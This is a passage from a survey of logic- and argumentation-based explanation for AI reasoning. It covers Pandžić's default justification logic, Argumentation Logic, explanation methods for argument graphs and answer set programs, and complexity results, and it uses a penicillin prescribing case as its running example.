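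If s is a sound reason for F, the sum axiom makes s+t a reason for F too, even if t is defeated. If such combinations counted, any set containing a successful undercut would undercut one of its own members. Pandžić therefore leaves the sum axiom out when working out which reasons a set must not undercut.

### The penicillin case as a default theory

The facts are lab:T, note:N and, later, test:K. The four rules become defaults.

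| Rule | Starts from | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | lab:T | (r1·lab):P |
| r2 | note:N | (r2·note):G |
| r3 | (r2·note):G | (r3·(r2·note)):¬P |
| r4 | test:K | (r4·test):¬(r2:(N → G)) |

Before the allergy test arrives, r1 and r3 support opposite advice. The original case settles this by ranking r3 above r1, but the logic has no rankings. It gives two preferred extensions, one for each piece of advice, and a grounded extension that contains the allergy but no advice.

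The modeller can replace the ranking with a fifth rule, r5. From (r2·note):G, r5 adds (r5·(r2·note)):¬(r1:(T → P)), which means that an allergy stops the infection test from supporting a prescription. This undercuts r1, so the warning prevails.

When the negative allergy test arrives, r4 undercuts r2. The conclusions of r2, r3 and r5 all have terms that contain r2, so the agent no longer accepts any of them. The accepted reasons are now r1·lab, for prescribing, and r4·test, for setting aside the step from the old note to an allergy. The agent recommends penicillin and concludes neither G nor ¬G, as it should. It never accepts P and ¬P together, so it avoids the justified contradiction that J produced.

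A doctor who could read the terms would see why three conclusions disappeared at once. An ASPIC+ argument shows the same dependence in its sub-arguments, so the advantage of the terms is that they are more compact.

### How closely the logic matches Dung's frameworks

Pandžić compares the two systems in both directions. In the translation from a default theory to a Dung framework, each rule that some run applies becomes an argument, each rebuttal becomes a pair of attacks, and each undercut becomes a one-way attack. The extensions then correspond under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The result covers only theories in which every defeat comes from a single rule's conclusion, because Dung's framework cannot represent several arguments that attack only in combination.

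In the other direction, some frameworks have no counterpart in the logic. The simplest is a single argument that attacks itself. Another has only three arguments, in a ring where A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. To undercut a rule, a conclusion has to contain the rule's warrant as a part. Around the ring, each warrant would contain the next, so each would be a proper part of itself, which no formula can be. Pandžić calls such frameworks unwarranted and gives a translation for all the others that preserves the four kinds of extension.

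The logic cannot express these rings, but Pandžić argues that they usually come from leaving something out. He uses an example from the literature in which three Dutch football clubs have played one another. Ajax has beaten Feyenoord, Feyenoord has beaten PSV and PSV has beaten Ajax. Each win seems to give one argument that the winner is the best club, and the three arguments attack one another in a ring. In Pandžić's version, each win gives two arguments, one that the winner is best and another that undercuts the loser's claim to be best. The logic accepts the three undercuts and rejects all three claims. The plain ring also leaves open which club is best, but it contains no accepted argument that explains why.

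The reply is less convincing for witnesses. If Bert calls Ernie unreliable, Ernie calls Elmo unreliable and Elmo calls Bert unreliable, a cycle of attacks seems to represent exactly what they said. Pandžić answers that these attacks target sources of information, not defeasible steps, and that stating them requires formulas about "everything Ernie says", which lead to paradoxes of self-reference. That may be right about the logic, but an agent that reads conflicting testimony still has to decide how to handle it.

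### The rationality postulates

If the known facts are consistent, every extension is consistent and closed under the rules of JT. The logic also satisfies the postulates of free precedence, which requires the agent to accept any argument not involved in a conflict, and exhaustiveness, which requires it to accept an argument if it accepts all the argument's parts.

Sub-argument closure fails as stated. The warrant r1:(T → P) is part of the argument for prescribing, but the agent can accept that argument without accepting the warrant. Pandžić replies that this still meets the postulate's purpose, because nothing the agent has accepted compromises the warrant and the extension contains another justification of T → P. The second point adds little, because that justification derives T → P from P itself and so could not reassure someone who doubted the step from T to P.

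Non-interference, which stops unrelated information from affecting a conclusion, holds for the semantics based on admissibility but fails for stable extensions, as John Pollock's "pink elephant" example shows. Robert reports that the elephant beside him looks pink, which is a reason to believe that it is pink. But Robert has a condition that makes him unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so the conclusion undercuts the reason for it. This theory has no stable extension. If someone adds this theory to the penicillin case, the combined theory has no stable extension, although the penicillin case had one on its own.

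### Is a logic better than a framework?

Pandžić's main claim is that the system is a logic, with its own definition of what follows from what. Pandžić regards ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation as frameworks for specifying systems, with rules outside the language of the statements. Pandžić expects an object-level logic to let programs manipulate arguments purely as symbols and to satisfy the postulates without extra restrictions.

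The warrant is the best evidence for the claim. ASPIC+ can also derive that a rule does not apply, but it does so through a name the modeller assigns to the rule. The formula u:(F → G) contains the rule's content, and the logic allows reasoning about that content, as in turning a rebuttal into an undercut.

However, the contrast with frameworks is smaller than it sounds. The default rules, the consistency check, the order of application and the definition of an acceptable set are all definitions about the language, much like Dung's, rather than JT formulas. The logic also lacks ASPIC+'s rankings and attacks on premises, though Pandžić handles attacks on premises in separate work. Without rankings, the modeller in the penicillin case had to write r5 by hand in place of the short statement "r3 outranks r1".

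### Weighted reasons

*A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* (Pandzic and Graff, 2024) attaches numbers to justification terms and proposes two ways to use them. In the first, the agent follows the procedure described above, applying rules selectively and taking the values from the resulting consistent collections. In the second, the agent applies all available rules at once and pools the reasons for and against each statement.

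An invented calculation shows the difference. Suppose the laboratory report supports prescribing with a weight of 0.6, a second positive test supports it with 0.5, and the allergy note opposes it with 0.8. Suppose also that pooling adds the supporting weights and subtracts the opposing one.

- With selective application, a run that starts with the infection tests never applies the rule against prescribing. The two supporting weights stand, and nothing reduces them. A run that starts with the allergy gives the opposite advice a weight of 0.8.
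- With pooling, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3 in favour of prescribing.

If the negative allergy test then undercuts the note and removes its 0.8, the pooled total rises to 1.1. Pooling gives one answer where selective application gives two. But the answer here is alarming, because even before the note is removed, two moderately good reasons to treat an infection outweigh a warning that the treatment could harm the patient. Simple addition also counts the same evidence twice if both tests used one contaminated sample. The weights also need a source, as base scores do in quantitative argumentation.

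Pandzic and Graff argue that their two methods show why combining logic and numbers in this way is an "intuitive" approach to explainable systems. It would take experiments to find out whether users find it intuitive.

### Rules with variables

The rules so far concern one patient or one table. Pandžić's paper in *Logics for New-Generation AI* (edited by Liao, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adds variables, so that a single rule can cover every individual, but it does not add the quantifiers "for all" and "there is".

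The test case is Tweety, who is a bird and a penguin. Given the rules "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", Reiter's default logic produces two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which Tweety does not, with no basis for preferring the second. Pandžić adds a third rule, by which being a penguin undercuts the step from "bird" to "flies". This leaves only the extension in which Tweety does not fly, and the general rule still holds for other birds. But the answer is built into the third rule, which replaces the ranking used in other default logics, and somebody has to know to write it.

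A traffic-sign example connects the logic to learned systems. Given an image of a sign, one neural network outputs a probability of 0.95 that the sign is an octagon, and another outputs 0.85 that it is red. These outputs become weighted reasons for "Octagon" and "Red", and each reason supports the conclusion that the sign is a stop sign through its own default rule. If the octagon turns out to be orange, it may be a hazardous-materials warning for trucks, which undercuts the inference from shape. In Romania, the yield sign is mostly red, so the sign's location can undercut the inference from colour.

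The undercuts attack the step from a red sign to a stop sign, but the weights measure how sure the networks are about shape and colour, not how reliable that step is. Pandžić leaves open exactly how an undercut should change a weight, and leaves tests on real datasets to future work.

### Proof by contradiction as a lost argument

Pandžić extends a logic to reach conclusions that deduction cannot. In *Argumentation for Propositional Logic and Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Kakas, Toni and Mancarella (2013) develop Argumentation Logic to show that classical deduction is itself close to argumentation, and to use this connection for defeasible reasoning.

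It concentrates on proof by contradiction, or reductio ad absurdum. To prove S by this method, a reasoner supposes ¬S, derives a contradiction and concludes S. Kakas, Mancarella and Toni (2018), in *On Argumentation Logic and Propositional Logic*, remove this rule and keep the others, calling what remains direct derivation. An argument is then a set of sentences that someone adds to the premises, and three definitions do the work of the missing rule:

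- **Attack:** one argument attacks another if the two, together with the premises, directly yield a contradiction.
- **Defence:** an agent defends against an attack by asserting the opposite of one of its sentences. If the attack contradicts the premises without any help, the empty argument, which adds nothing to them, is defence enough.
- **Acceptability:** an argument is acceptable if it has an acceptable defence against every attack.

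A sentence follows from the premises if it is acceptable and its negation is not. The empty argument is always acceptable because nothing can attack it.

Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who wants to know whether to avoid steroids (S). Let V be "get the hepatitis B vaccine" and J "travel to Africa". The premises are:

- ¬(¬S ∧ V): nobody should have the vaccine without avoiding steroids.
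- ¬(J ∧ ¬V): nobody should travel to Africa without the vaccine.
- J: the traveller is going to Africa.

The classical proof has one reductio inside another:

1. Suppose ¬S.
2. Suppose ¬V as well. With J, this gives J ∧ ¬V, which contradicts the second premise. So V.
3. Now ¬S ∧ V, which contradicts the first premise. So S.

As a debate, the proof begins with someone who argues for ¬S, against avoiding steroids. An opponent replies with V, that the traveller needs the vaccine. V attacks ¬S because together they contradict the first premise. The only possible defence is ¬V, to skip the vaccine. But the traveller is going to Africa, so ¬V contradicts the premises on its own, and the empty argument attacks it. This leaves ¬S without a defence, so S follows.

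Not every classical proof can be read as a debate in this way. Another proof of S supposes ¬S, then supposes V, reaches a contradiction and infers ¬V. The final contradiction follows from ¬V, J and the second premise, without using ¬S directly. In a debate, the opponent would be attacking ¬S with an objection that was already absurd. Kakas and colleagues therefore require the supposition to be needed for the contradiction, which they call the genuine absurdity property.

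They prove that when the premises are consistent, any conclusion with a classical proof also has a proof that meets this requirement. Argumentation Logic and propositional logic therefore have the same consequences in that case. This supports Kakas's view, in *Argumentation*, that strict logical reasoning is a boundary case of argumentation, at least for propositional logic.

### Reasoning from contradictory premises

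Classical logic and Argumentation Logic differ when the premises are inconsistent. Suppose a hospital's program stores the penicillin rules as strict premises, T → P, N → G and G → ¬P, along with the facts T and N. (In Argumentation Logic, T → P is written as ¬(T ∧ ¬P), and the others likewise.) In classical logic, one can then prove that some other patient needs insulin by assuming that the patient does not, deriving a contradiction from the penicillin premises, and rejecting the assumption, even though it played no part in the contradiction. Argumentation Logic blocks this last step. Since the premises do not mention insulin, it treats "needs insulin" and "does not need insulin" alike, and neither follows.

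But it does not resolve the original conflict. The argument ¬P fails because it contradicts T and the first rule. G attacks the argument P, and the only defence, ¬G, contradicts N and the second rule. Neither piece of advice is acceptable, so the agent gives none. It also cannot use the ranking of r3 above r1, which would have produced a warning. The later allergy test helps only if the modeller rewrites r2 to include the exception.

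Strict rules also cause trouble before the conflict appears. T and the three rules alone are consistent, and they imply P. The third rule then gives ¬G, and the second gives ¬N. The agent has thus deduced from a positive infection test that the patient's file contains no allergy note. Pandžić's defaults avoid this because they can be applied in only one direction.

In *On the Extension of Argumentation Logic*, Kakas and Mancarella make the system more tolerant of contradiction. In the original version, an argument has to answer every attack, although an attack that directly contradicts the premises is easy to answer. The extension also lets an argument ignore attacks that defeat themselves indirectly, by ruling out a defence they need. When the premises are consistent, the extension adds no new conclusions. Kakas and Mancarella leave to future work premises from which a contradiction follows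 directly, such as a file containing both P and ¬P.

### From small examples to working programs

Both logics have strong theorems and very small examples: a table, a penguin, three football clubs and one traveller. Small examples are normal when the aim is to prove that a definition has the intended properties, but they do not show that a modeller could write the rules for a hospital, where each possible exception may need its own undercut.

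Computing the answer could also be hard. Ten default rules that start from known facts and do not conflict can fire in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, all with the same result. A sensible program would merge these orders, but ten independent conflicts would still leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different collections. Each new conclusion also needs a consistency check, which is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem for propositional logic.

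Default justification logic seems to have no published implementation, and no practical system appears to use Argumentation Logic. The traffic-sign pipeline has been designed but not built. Krause, Ambler, Gøransson and Fox developed an older, related logic that labels formulas with arguments, and Pandžić notes that it has been used in applications that support medical diagnosis. Their logic left open how to decide which arguments to accept using symbols alone, and default justification logic fills that gap.

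The two approaches differ in readability. Kakas and colleagues can turn a proof into an exchange about vaccines and steroids that needs no symbols, at least when the proof is short. Pandžić's terms are harder to read. In the traffic-sign example, the reason that undercuts the inference from shape is u4·(u3·((d·tshape)·tcolor′)), which is hard to understand without a key to its five symbols. A program could attach an English phrase to each rule, as MYCIN did with its primitive functions. The phrases would have to distinguish "the old note is no longer evidence of an allergy" from "the patient has no allergy", because a doctor could easily confuse the two.

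## How do the three methods answer "why", "why not" and "what would change it"?

All three methods give the same final advice on the penicillin case, but each leaves out a different part of the explanation. The table covers the case after the negative allergy test arrives. Its terms follow Pandžić's default justification logic, because J, JT and LP cannot withdraw a conclusion.

| Question | Inference trace | Justification terms | Argument graph |
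|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agent derive the advice? | Nine log entries in order, including the advice it withdrew | r1·lab, without the order of events | Argument A, without the order of events |
| Why accept it? | T is on file and r1 fired | The laboratory report and r1 justify P | A's only attacker, B, is OUT |
| Why not the opposite? | Entries 4 to 8, if the engine tried r2 before r4 | r4·test undercuts r2, and the term for ¬P contains r2 | C defeats B |
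| What would reverse it? | Run the program again without K | Remove r4·test and work out again which reasons survive | Remove C and label the graph again |
| Can a machine check it? | Yes, one entry at a time | Yes, easily if a key gives the statement behind each symbol | Yes, one argument at a time |
| How large does it grow? | One entry for every step, including dead ends | It can double each time a step reuses a conclusion | One argument for every way of deriving each conclusion |

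Only the log records what the agent did, and that is not always what a reader needs. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) distinguishes the process by which a judge discovers an answer from the justification the judge gives for it. It argues that describing the process cannot replace giving the justification, partly because the process includes wrong turns that don't affect whether the decision is right. Someone investigating why the agent told a doctor to withhold penicillin that morning would want the log entries that record those wrong turns. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it now would not need most of them, but should still be told about the old note.

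### Turning a log into terms

A program can convert the log for patient 7 into terms by going through it entry by entry.

| Log entry | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 7 (inputs) | lab:T, note:N and test:K |
| 2 (r1 fires) | (r1·lab):P |
| 4 (r2 fires) | (r2·note):G |
| 5 (r3 fires) | (r3·(r2·note)):¬P |
| 6 (conflict) | no term |
| 8 (r4 fires) | (r4·test):¬(r2:(N → G)) |
| 9 (r1 fires again) | (r1·lab):P, the same as entry 2 |

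The nine log entries produce seven different terms. The terms don't record the order of events, or that the agent gave the same advice twice with a warning in between. Entry 6 has no term because terms cannot express that r3 ranks above r1, which is why the default theory needed r5. A program with a key to the symbols can rebuild a derivation tree from a term, but it cannot rebuild the log.

Terms can also be much longer than the traces they come from. A trace records each conclusion once, and later steps refer to it by its entry number, whereas a term written out in full repeats the whole reason each time the conclusion is used. If a derivation has ten stages and each stage uses the previous conclusion twice, the trace has a few dozen entries, but the starting fact appears 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times in the final term. Programs can avoid this by storing each repeated part once and pointing to it,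 which in effect turns the term back into a trace.

### Which arguments explain the advice?

"A is accepted because it belongs to the grounded extension" is a correct answer, but it gives the doctor no reason. Listing the whole extension is not much better, since some of its members may have nothing to do with A. To see how researchers pick out the relevant ones, add two arguments to the penicillin case:

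- **D:** the patient took amoxicillin last year without a reaction, so r2 does not apply. D attacks B.
- **F:** the patient is due for a tetanus booster. F attacks nothing, and nothing attacks F.

The grounded extension is now {A, C, D, F}.

*On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (Fan and Toni, 2015) introduced "related admissible" sets for this purpose. A related admissible set is an admissible set whose members all defend one member, the topic. An argument counts as defending itself, and it can defend another indirectly by defending one of that argument's defenders. With A as the topic, the related admissible sets are {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, C, D}. F is in none of them because it does not defend A. The third set includes every reason, and Fan and Toni call the first two compact because neither contains a smaller explanation.

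Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, built a more general framework that includes Fan and Toni's explanations as a special case. Their basic explanation of why an extension contains A is the set of A's defenders in that extension, here {C, D}. They then work out which of the defenders the advice needs:

- A set of relevant arguments is **sufficient** if it is conflict-free and defends both itself and A against every attack. {C}, {D} and {C, D} are all sufficient.
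- A relevant argument is **necessary** if no admissible set contains A without it. Neither C nor D is necessary, because either can defend A alone.

The answer can change when we consider the premises and rules within the arguments. Suppose C and D both have the same letter from an allergy clinic as a premise. The letter is then necessary even though neither argument is. Borg and Bex therefore break arguments into premises or rules before they work out what is necessary. This gives the doctor a more useful answer because it identifies which document to check.

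Once a program has the extension, it can find A's defenders by following the attacks backwards from A. An argument defends A if it is an even number of attacks away and attacks A if the number is odd. In a graph with loops, the same argument can do both. Borg and Bex give a polynomial-time algorithm for this and illustrate the framework with an argumentation system that the Netherlands Police use.

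The method gives an empty explanation in the simplest case. Before the old note arrives, nothing attacks A, so A has no defenders to list. Borg and Bex prove that an accepted argument has an empty explanation exactly when nothing attacks it, and advise developers to supply a separate message for that case. A fuller version of their explanation pairs the premises of an argument with the premises of its defenders. In the original penicillin case this gives ⟨{T}, {K}⟩, meaning that the positive infection test provides an argument for penicillin and the negative allergy test provides an argument that defends it. The pair leaves out the old note, N, so unless the program also prints the attackers, the doctor learns that the advice has a defence but not what the defence is against.

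This kind of explanation doesn't require the reader to agree. Rotolo and Sartor treat a decision as justified for someone if the reasons for it prevail given that person's beliefs and values, and as explained if those reasons prevail given the decision-maker's. Before the allergy test arrives, the agent's warning depends on ranking r3 above r1. For a doctor who ranked r1 above r3, A would defeat B, so the agent's graph would explain the warning to that doctor without justifying it.

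### Why not the other option?

To explain why an extension leaves an argument out, Borg and Bex collect the argument's direct and indirect attackers and keep those that the extension does not attack. For B, these are C and D. Either is sufficient to keep B out, and neither is necessary.

This works well for a clear defeat but less well for a stand-off. In Hunter's example of the diuretic and the beta blocker, the argument for each drug is the explanation for not accepting the other. Both explanations are correct, but the patient learns little from them.

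Miller's review of the psychology of explanation stresses that people who ask "why this?" often mean "why this instead of that?" *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to weighted argument graphs. It scores each argument by its effect on the gap between two options. In the simplest version, the score is how much the gap shrinks when the argument is removed.

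Suppose the agent compares penicillin with an antibiotic from another family. The infection test supports both drugs. The allergy warning attacks only penicillin, and the negative allergy test attacks the warning. All base scores are 0.5, and DF-QuAD calculates the strengths.

| Argument removed | Other antibiotic | Penicillin | Gap | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | |
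| Infection test | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Allergy warning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Negative allergy test | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

If the doctor asks why the agent recommends the other antibiotic, the answer is the infection test, which raises that drug's score by 0.25 and is the only thing that affects it. The answer to "why not penicillin?" is the allergy warning, which is not part of the first answer. The infection test doesn't explain why the agent prefers one drug to the other, because it raises both scores equally.

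Yin and colleagues tested this on a classifier with a racial bias they had planted. They altered the labels in a dataset about criminal defendants, trained a small neural network on it to predict risk categories, and translated the network into a weighted argument graph. For one defendant, changing only the recorded race lowered the prediction from medium to low risk. Of the eight inputs, race had the smallest effect on the score for "medium" but the largest on the gap between "medium" and "low". Across 141 such defendants, race ranked 5.16 on average for the single score and 2.62 for the gap.

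In that test, they measured how sensitive the gap was to small changes in each input. A third version uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages an argument's contribution over all combinations of the others. Only the removal version guarantees that taking away an argument with a positive contribution narrows the gap. Yin and colleagues have not yet studied whether contrastive explanations help users.

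### Why deleting one argument can mislead

Deleting one argument at a time can show what a conclusion depends on, but it misses arguments that can replace each other. In the original penicillin case, deleting C makes B IN and A OUT. Once the agent also has D, deleting either C or D leaves the other to defeat B. Neither appears to matter, although together they are the only reason the agent set the warning aside.

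A backup argument can also hide a cause. Suppose D is absent and the hospital lets a specialist's opinion set aside an old allergy note, but only if there is no allergy test on file. An argument H, based on such an opinion, attacks B, but C attacks H because there is a test on file. C therefore defeats both B and H. If someone deletes C, H takes effect and defeats B, so the advice stays the same. This makes C look irrelevant, although it was the only argument defeating B before the deletion.

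Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, borrow a remedy from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They set an argument's label by hand and let the rest of the graph adjust. They can change several labels at once, and can hold other arguments at their actual labels. In the graph with D, they set both C and D to OUT. B becomes IN and A becomes OUT, so C and D are jointly a cause of A's acceptance. In the graph with H, they set C to OUT and hold H at OUT, its actual label. Again B becomes IN and A becomes OUT, so C is a cause by itself. A set of labels must also contain nothing superfluous to count as a cause.

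The methods give these answers about A's acceptance in the two graphs:

| Method | C and D both defeat B | C defeats B and the backup H |
|---|---|---|
| Compact related admissible sets | {A, C} and {A, D} | {A, C} |
| Sufficient sets of defenders | {C}, {D} and {C, D} | {C} |
| Necessary defenders | none | C |
| Deleting one defender at a time | no effect | no effect |
| Causes among the accepted defenders, with other labels held fixed | C and D together | C |

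The necessary defenders match the cause in the second graph but miss the joint cause in the first. Liu and colleagues also examine a rival method, which looks for the most similar labelling of the same graph that gives the topic a different label. It finds nothing in either case, because each graph has only one complete labelling. Their own method has no algorithm or complexity analysis yet. It also comes from causal models without loops, and they leave a version better suited to argument graphs with loops to later work.

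In practice, a doctor who wants to know what could change the advice will be thinking of facts and rules, not arguments. Rotolo and Sartor look for the smallest sets of facts or norms whose presence or removal would block a legal conclusion. In the penicillin case, the answer depends on whether the doctor asks what would stop the agent recommending penicillin or what would make it advise against it. Removing any one of T, K, r1 and r4 would stop the recommendation, but only removing K or r4 would reverse it. If either T or r1 is removed, the agent has no reason to prescribe, but C still defeats the warning, so it gives no advice either way.

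Sometimes the advice has already changed, and the user wants to know why. Kampik and colleagues work through an example in which a trader must buy or sell a commodity, and the strengths of arguments simply add and subtract. At first, selling scores 4 and buying scores 2. Then three things change:

- A market condition that favours buying and counts against selling gets a higher initial strength.
- A new argument against selling appears.
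- A third argument appears, which weakens the market condition and strengthens the new argument against selling.

Selling falls to 0, and buying stays at 2. Either of the first two changes would have been enough by itself to end selling's lead, so each is a sufficient explanation of the loss. Undoing the first would not restore the lead, because the other two changes would still leave the options level. The trader could restore it by undoing the second, the new argument against selling.

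### One program explained two ways

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming used for tasks such as planning and scheduling. It is a good test bed because researchers have explained its results with both step-by-step derivations and arguments. A rule such as P ← T, not W means "conclude P if T holds and nothing establishes W". The program's output, called an answer set, lists the statements that hold without giving reasons for them.

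With W for "withhold penicillin", in place of ¬P, the penicillin case becomes:

- P ← T, not W
- G ← N, not K
- W ← G
- T, N and K are facts.

To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, remove the remaining "not" conditions, and derive everything that follows. The set is an answer set if we derive exactly the statements in it. For {T, N, K, P}, K contradicts "not K", so we delete the second rule. W is not in the set, so the first rule becomes P ← T. The statements that follow are T, N, K and P, so this is an answer set, and the program has no other.

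Enrico Pontelli, Tran Cao Son and Omar Elkhatib introduced "off-line justifications" in 2009. These are graphs that go from statement to statement through the rules. For P, the graph amounts to this:

1. P is true because T is true and W is false.
2. T is a fact.
3. W is false because its only rule needs G, which is false.
4. G is false because its only rule needs K to be absent, and K is true.
5. K is a fact.

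Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, use attack trees instead. They first turn the program into arguments, treating each "not" as an assumption that other arguments can attack. This program gives three that matter here:

- **A:** from T, assuming "not W", conclude P.
- **B:** from N, assuming "not K", conclude W.
- **C:** K is a fact.

B attacks A's assumption, and C attacks B's. The tree for P has A at the root with a plus sign, B below it with a minus sign, and C below B with a plus sign. The method also answers "why not" with a tree, which has a minus sign at its root because the statement is false, as Fandinno and Schulz (2018) explain in their survey of these methods, *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*. The tree for W has B at the root and C below it.

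The off-line justification omits the old note, N, because N is true and so plays no part in making G false. The attack tree includes N as a premise of B but omits G, the allergy itself, because each argument lists only its starting points and its conclusion. Schulz, Sergot and Toni make the same choice for a related method in *Argumentation-Based Answer Set Justification*. They argue that intermediate conclusions would make explanations of large programs confusing, but note that the method could easily include them. The tree is better for the doctor here because it includes the note, which someone can check. A programmer looking for a faulty rule would prefer the step-by-step version.

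Schulz and Toni's method can also translate the tree back into statements linked by support and attack. The result includes only the part of the answer set that supports and defends the statement in question, so an unrelated fact about a tetanus booster would not appear.

The translation from program to arguments loses some conflicts. Schulz, Sergot and Toni's main example is a program about a wounded bird. Its rules are that birds fly unless they are abnormal, wounded birds are abnormal, and wounded things do not fly. The answer set contains "does not fly", but in the argument graph the argument for "does not fly" does not attack the argument for "flies", because all attacks are on "not" assumptions. The explanation of why "flies" fails therefore includes the bird's abnormality but not the direct reason, which is that wounded things do not fly. The penicillin program avoids this problem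 only because its first rule contains "not W".

Programs with several answer sets are harder to explain. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, use a program about a 25-year-old donkey. The owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. In one answer set the owner sells the donkey, and in the other it becomes a musician. The available methods explain the sale in different ways:

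- A tool called xASP2 traces the sale to the donkey's age and marks "not a musician" as an assumption.
- Another tool, xclingo, draws only the positive links, so the alternative career does not appear. For the penicillin program, it would connect P to T and leave out the allergy, just as the derivation tree does. It also cannot explain why a statement is absent from an answer set.
- An attack tree never ends, because the argument for the sale and the argument for the music attack each other in turn.

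None of them shows why the owner sells the donkey instead of letting it play, because the program contains no reason to prefer either.

Eiter and colleagues describe another approach, which answers "why?" by looking for a contradiction. To explain P, a program forbids P, fixes every other statement as it is, and looks for why no answer set remains. In the penicillin program, the contradiction needs only the first rule, T and the absence of W. This explanation also leaves out the old note.

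### Cyc keeps both kinds of record

A system can keep both a trace and a set of arguments. Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, does this, as Lenat and Gary Marcus describe in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Cyc stores the line of reasoning behind an answer, so a user can inspect the steps. Most of its knowledge holds only by default, so it may find support for several conflicting answers. It then gathers the arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to decide which arguments prevail. Under one such rule, a more specific argument prevails over a more general one.

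A system like this could show the doctor the steps from the old note to "do not prescribe", together with the argument that defeated them. But the paper describes Cyc's design from its founder's point of view, and does not test whether users understand the explanations or whether the rules pick the right argument.

### How hard is it to find and check an answer?

Checking a trace is fast, but checking a term can be harder. Nikolai Krupski showed that, for LP, deciding whether a given term t justifies a given formula F is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Samuel Buss and Roman Kuznets later showed that for many justification logics the problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. A bare term does not specify which axiom each constant stands for, or which half of each sum provides the justification, so the checker has to find out. If each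 claim comes with a finite list of what its constants justify, as Artemov and Kuznets require, the check takes polynomial time.

Deciding whether a formula is a theorem is harder still. For J, JT and LP, under the usual conditions on the constants, the problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ. Problems in this class have the form "for every choice of one thing, is there a suitable choice of another?" The same problem for S4, the epistemic logic that corresponds to LP, is complete for PSPACE, which contains Π₂ᵖ and is probably larger. So the terms, if anything, make the logic easier to decide.

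For argument graphs, the difficulty depends on the kind of extension. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres proved most of the hardness results in this table in 1996, and Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon added the Π₂ᵖ result in 2002. coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample instead of a proposed solution.

| Kind of extension | Is A in at least one? | Is A in all of them? | Is this set one of them? |
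|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial |

The preferred extensions are the hardest because they are the largest admissible sets. To show that A is in all of them, a program has to show that every admissible set fits inside an admissible set that contains A. The grounded extension can be computed without this search, which is a practical reason to use it. These results assume the graph is already built. Building it can be the larger task, since the number of arguments for a conclusion can double with each step in the reasoning behind it.

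If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. NP-hardness alone does not establish how much longer than polynomial time the best method must take, or that the cases people meet in practice are difficult.

Many of the fastest programs for these problems translate the graph into propositional logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a set of formulas true. Such programs have done well in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, which began in 2015. One of them is μ-toksia, from the University of Helsinki. For stable extensions, the translation uses one variable per argument, which is true exactly when the variables for all its attackers are false. The penicillin case becomes:

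- C
- B ↔ ¬C
- A ↔ ¬B

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". The only solution makes C and A true and B false. Answering questions about all preferred extensions usually takes repeated calls to the solver.

To show that A is in every stable extension, the program adds ¬A and runs the solver. If it finds no solution, many solvers can output a proof that none exists, which another program can check. The proof is an inference trace, and like other traces it can be too long to follow. In the penicillin case it is short: ¬A gives B, B gives ¬C, and ¬C contradicts C.

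## Are arguments easier for people to follow than proof traces?

Advocates of formal argumentation often call arguments more intuitive than proofs. If they are right, a doctor should understand the penicillin advice better from the labelled graph of arguments A, B and C than from the nine-entry log. Much of the support for this claim comes from general psychology. Some experiments also ask people to read explanations or judge arguments, but most of them test something slightly different.

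### The psychological case

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved to help people communicate. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* explains that a listener who accepted every claim would be easy to manipulate, so listeners benefit from asking for reasons and looking for counterarguments. Speakers also benefit from giving reasons, because careful listeners won't believe them otherwise. On this theory, people who reason alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe. They do better in discussion, provided everyone wants the right answer, because each person looks for objections the others missed. An explanation that sets out an objection and the reply to it should therefore suit the way people reason.

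People also prefer explanations that leave most things out. Miller's review stressed that people often ask why one thing happened rather than another, which makes most causes irrelevant. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive science research showing that people prefer short explanations. It concludes that what it calls necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient reasons, because the former are more compact and typically fewer. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) also draws on the social sciences in looking for ways to make argument-based explanations smaller. An argument graph makes this selection easy, since a program can follow the attacks back from a conclusion and ignore everything else.

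Arguments also fit naturally into conversation, where people can ask for more. Modgil cites studies showing that junior doctors acquire more than half of their clinical reasoning skills on ward rounds, where senior doctors challenge their assumptions and suggest other diagnoses. Modgil imagines a program that would do what the senior doctors do.

Some advocates, including Kakas, go further and propose argumentation as the foundation of human-centred AI, much as classical logic is the foundation of computing. Human-centred AI here means systems that work alongside people as companions or expert advisers. Such systems will often have several acceptable answers and no provably best one, so they need to explain what makes an answer acceptable, in a form that matches how their users think.

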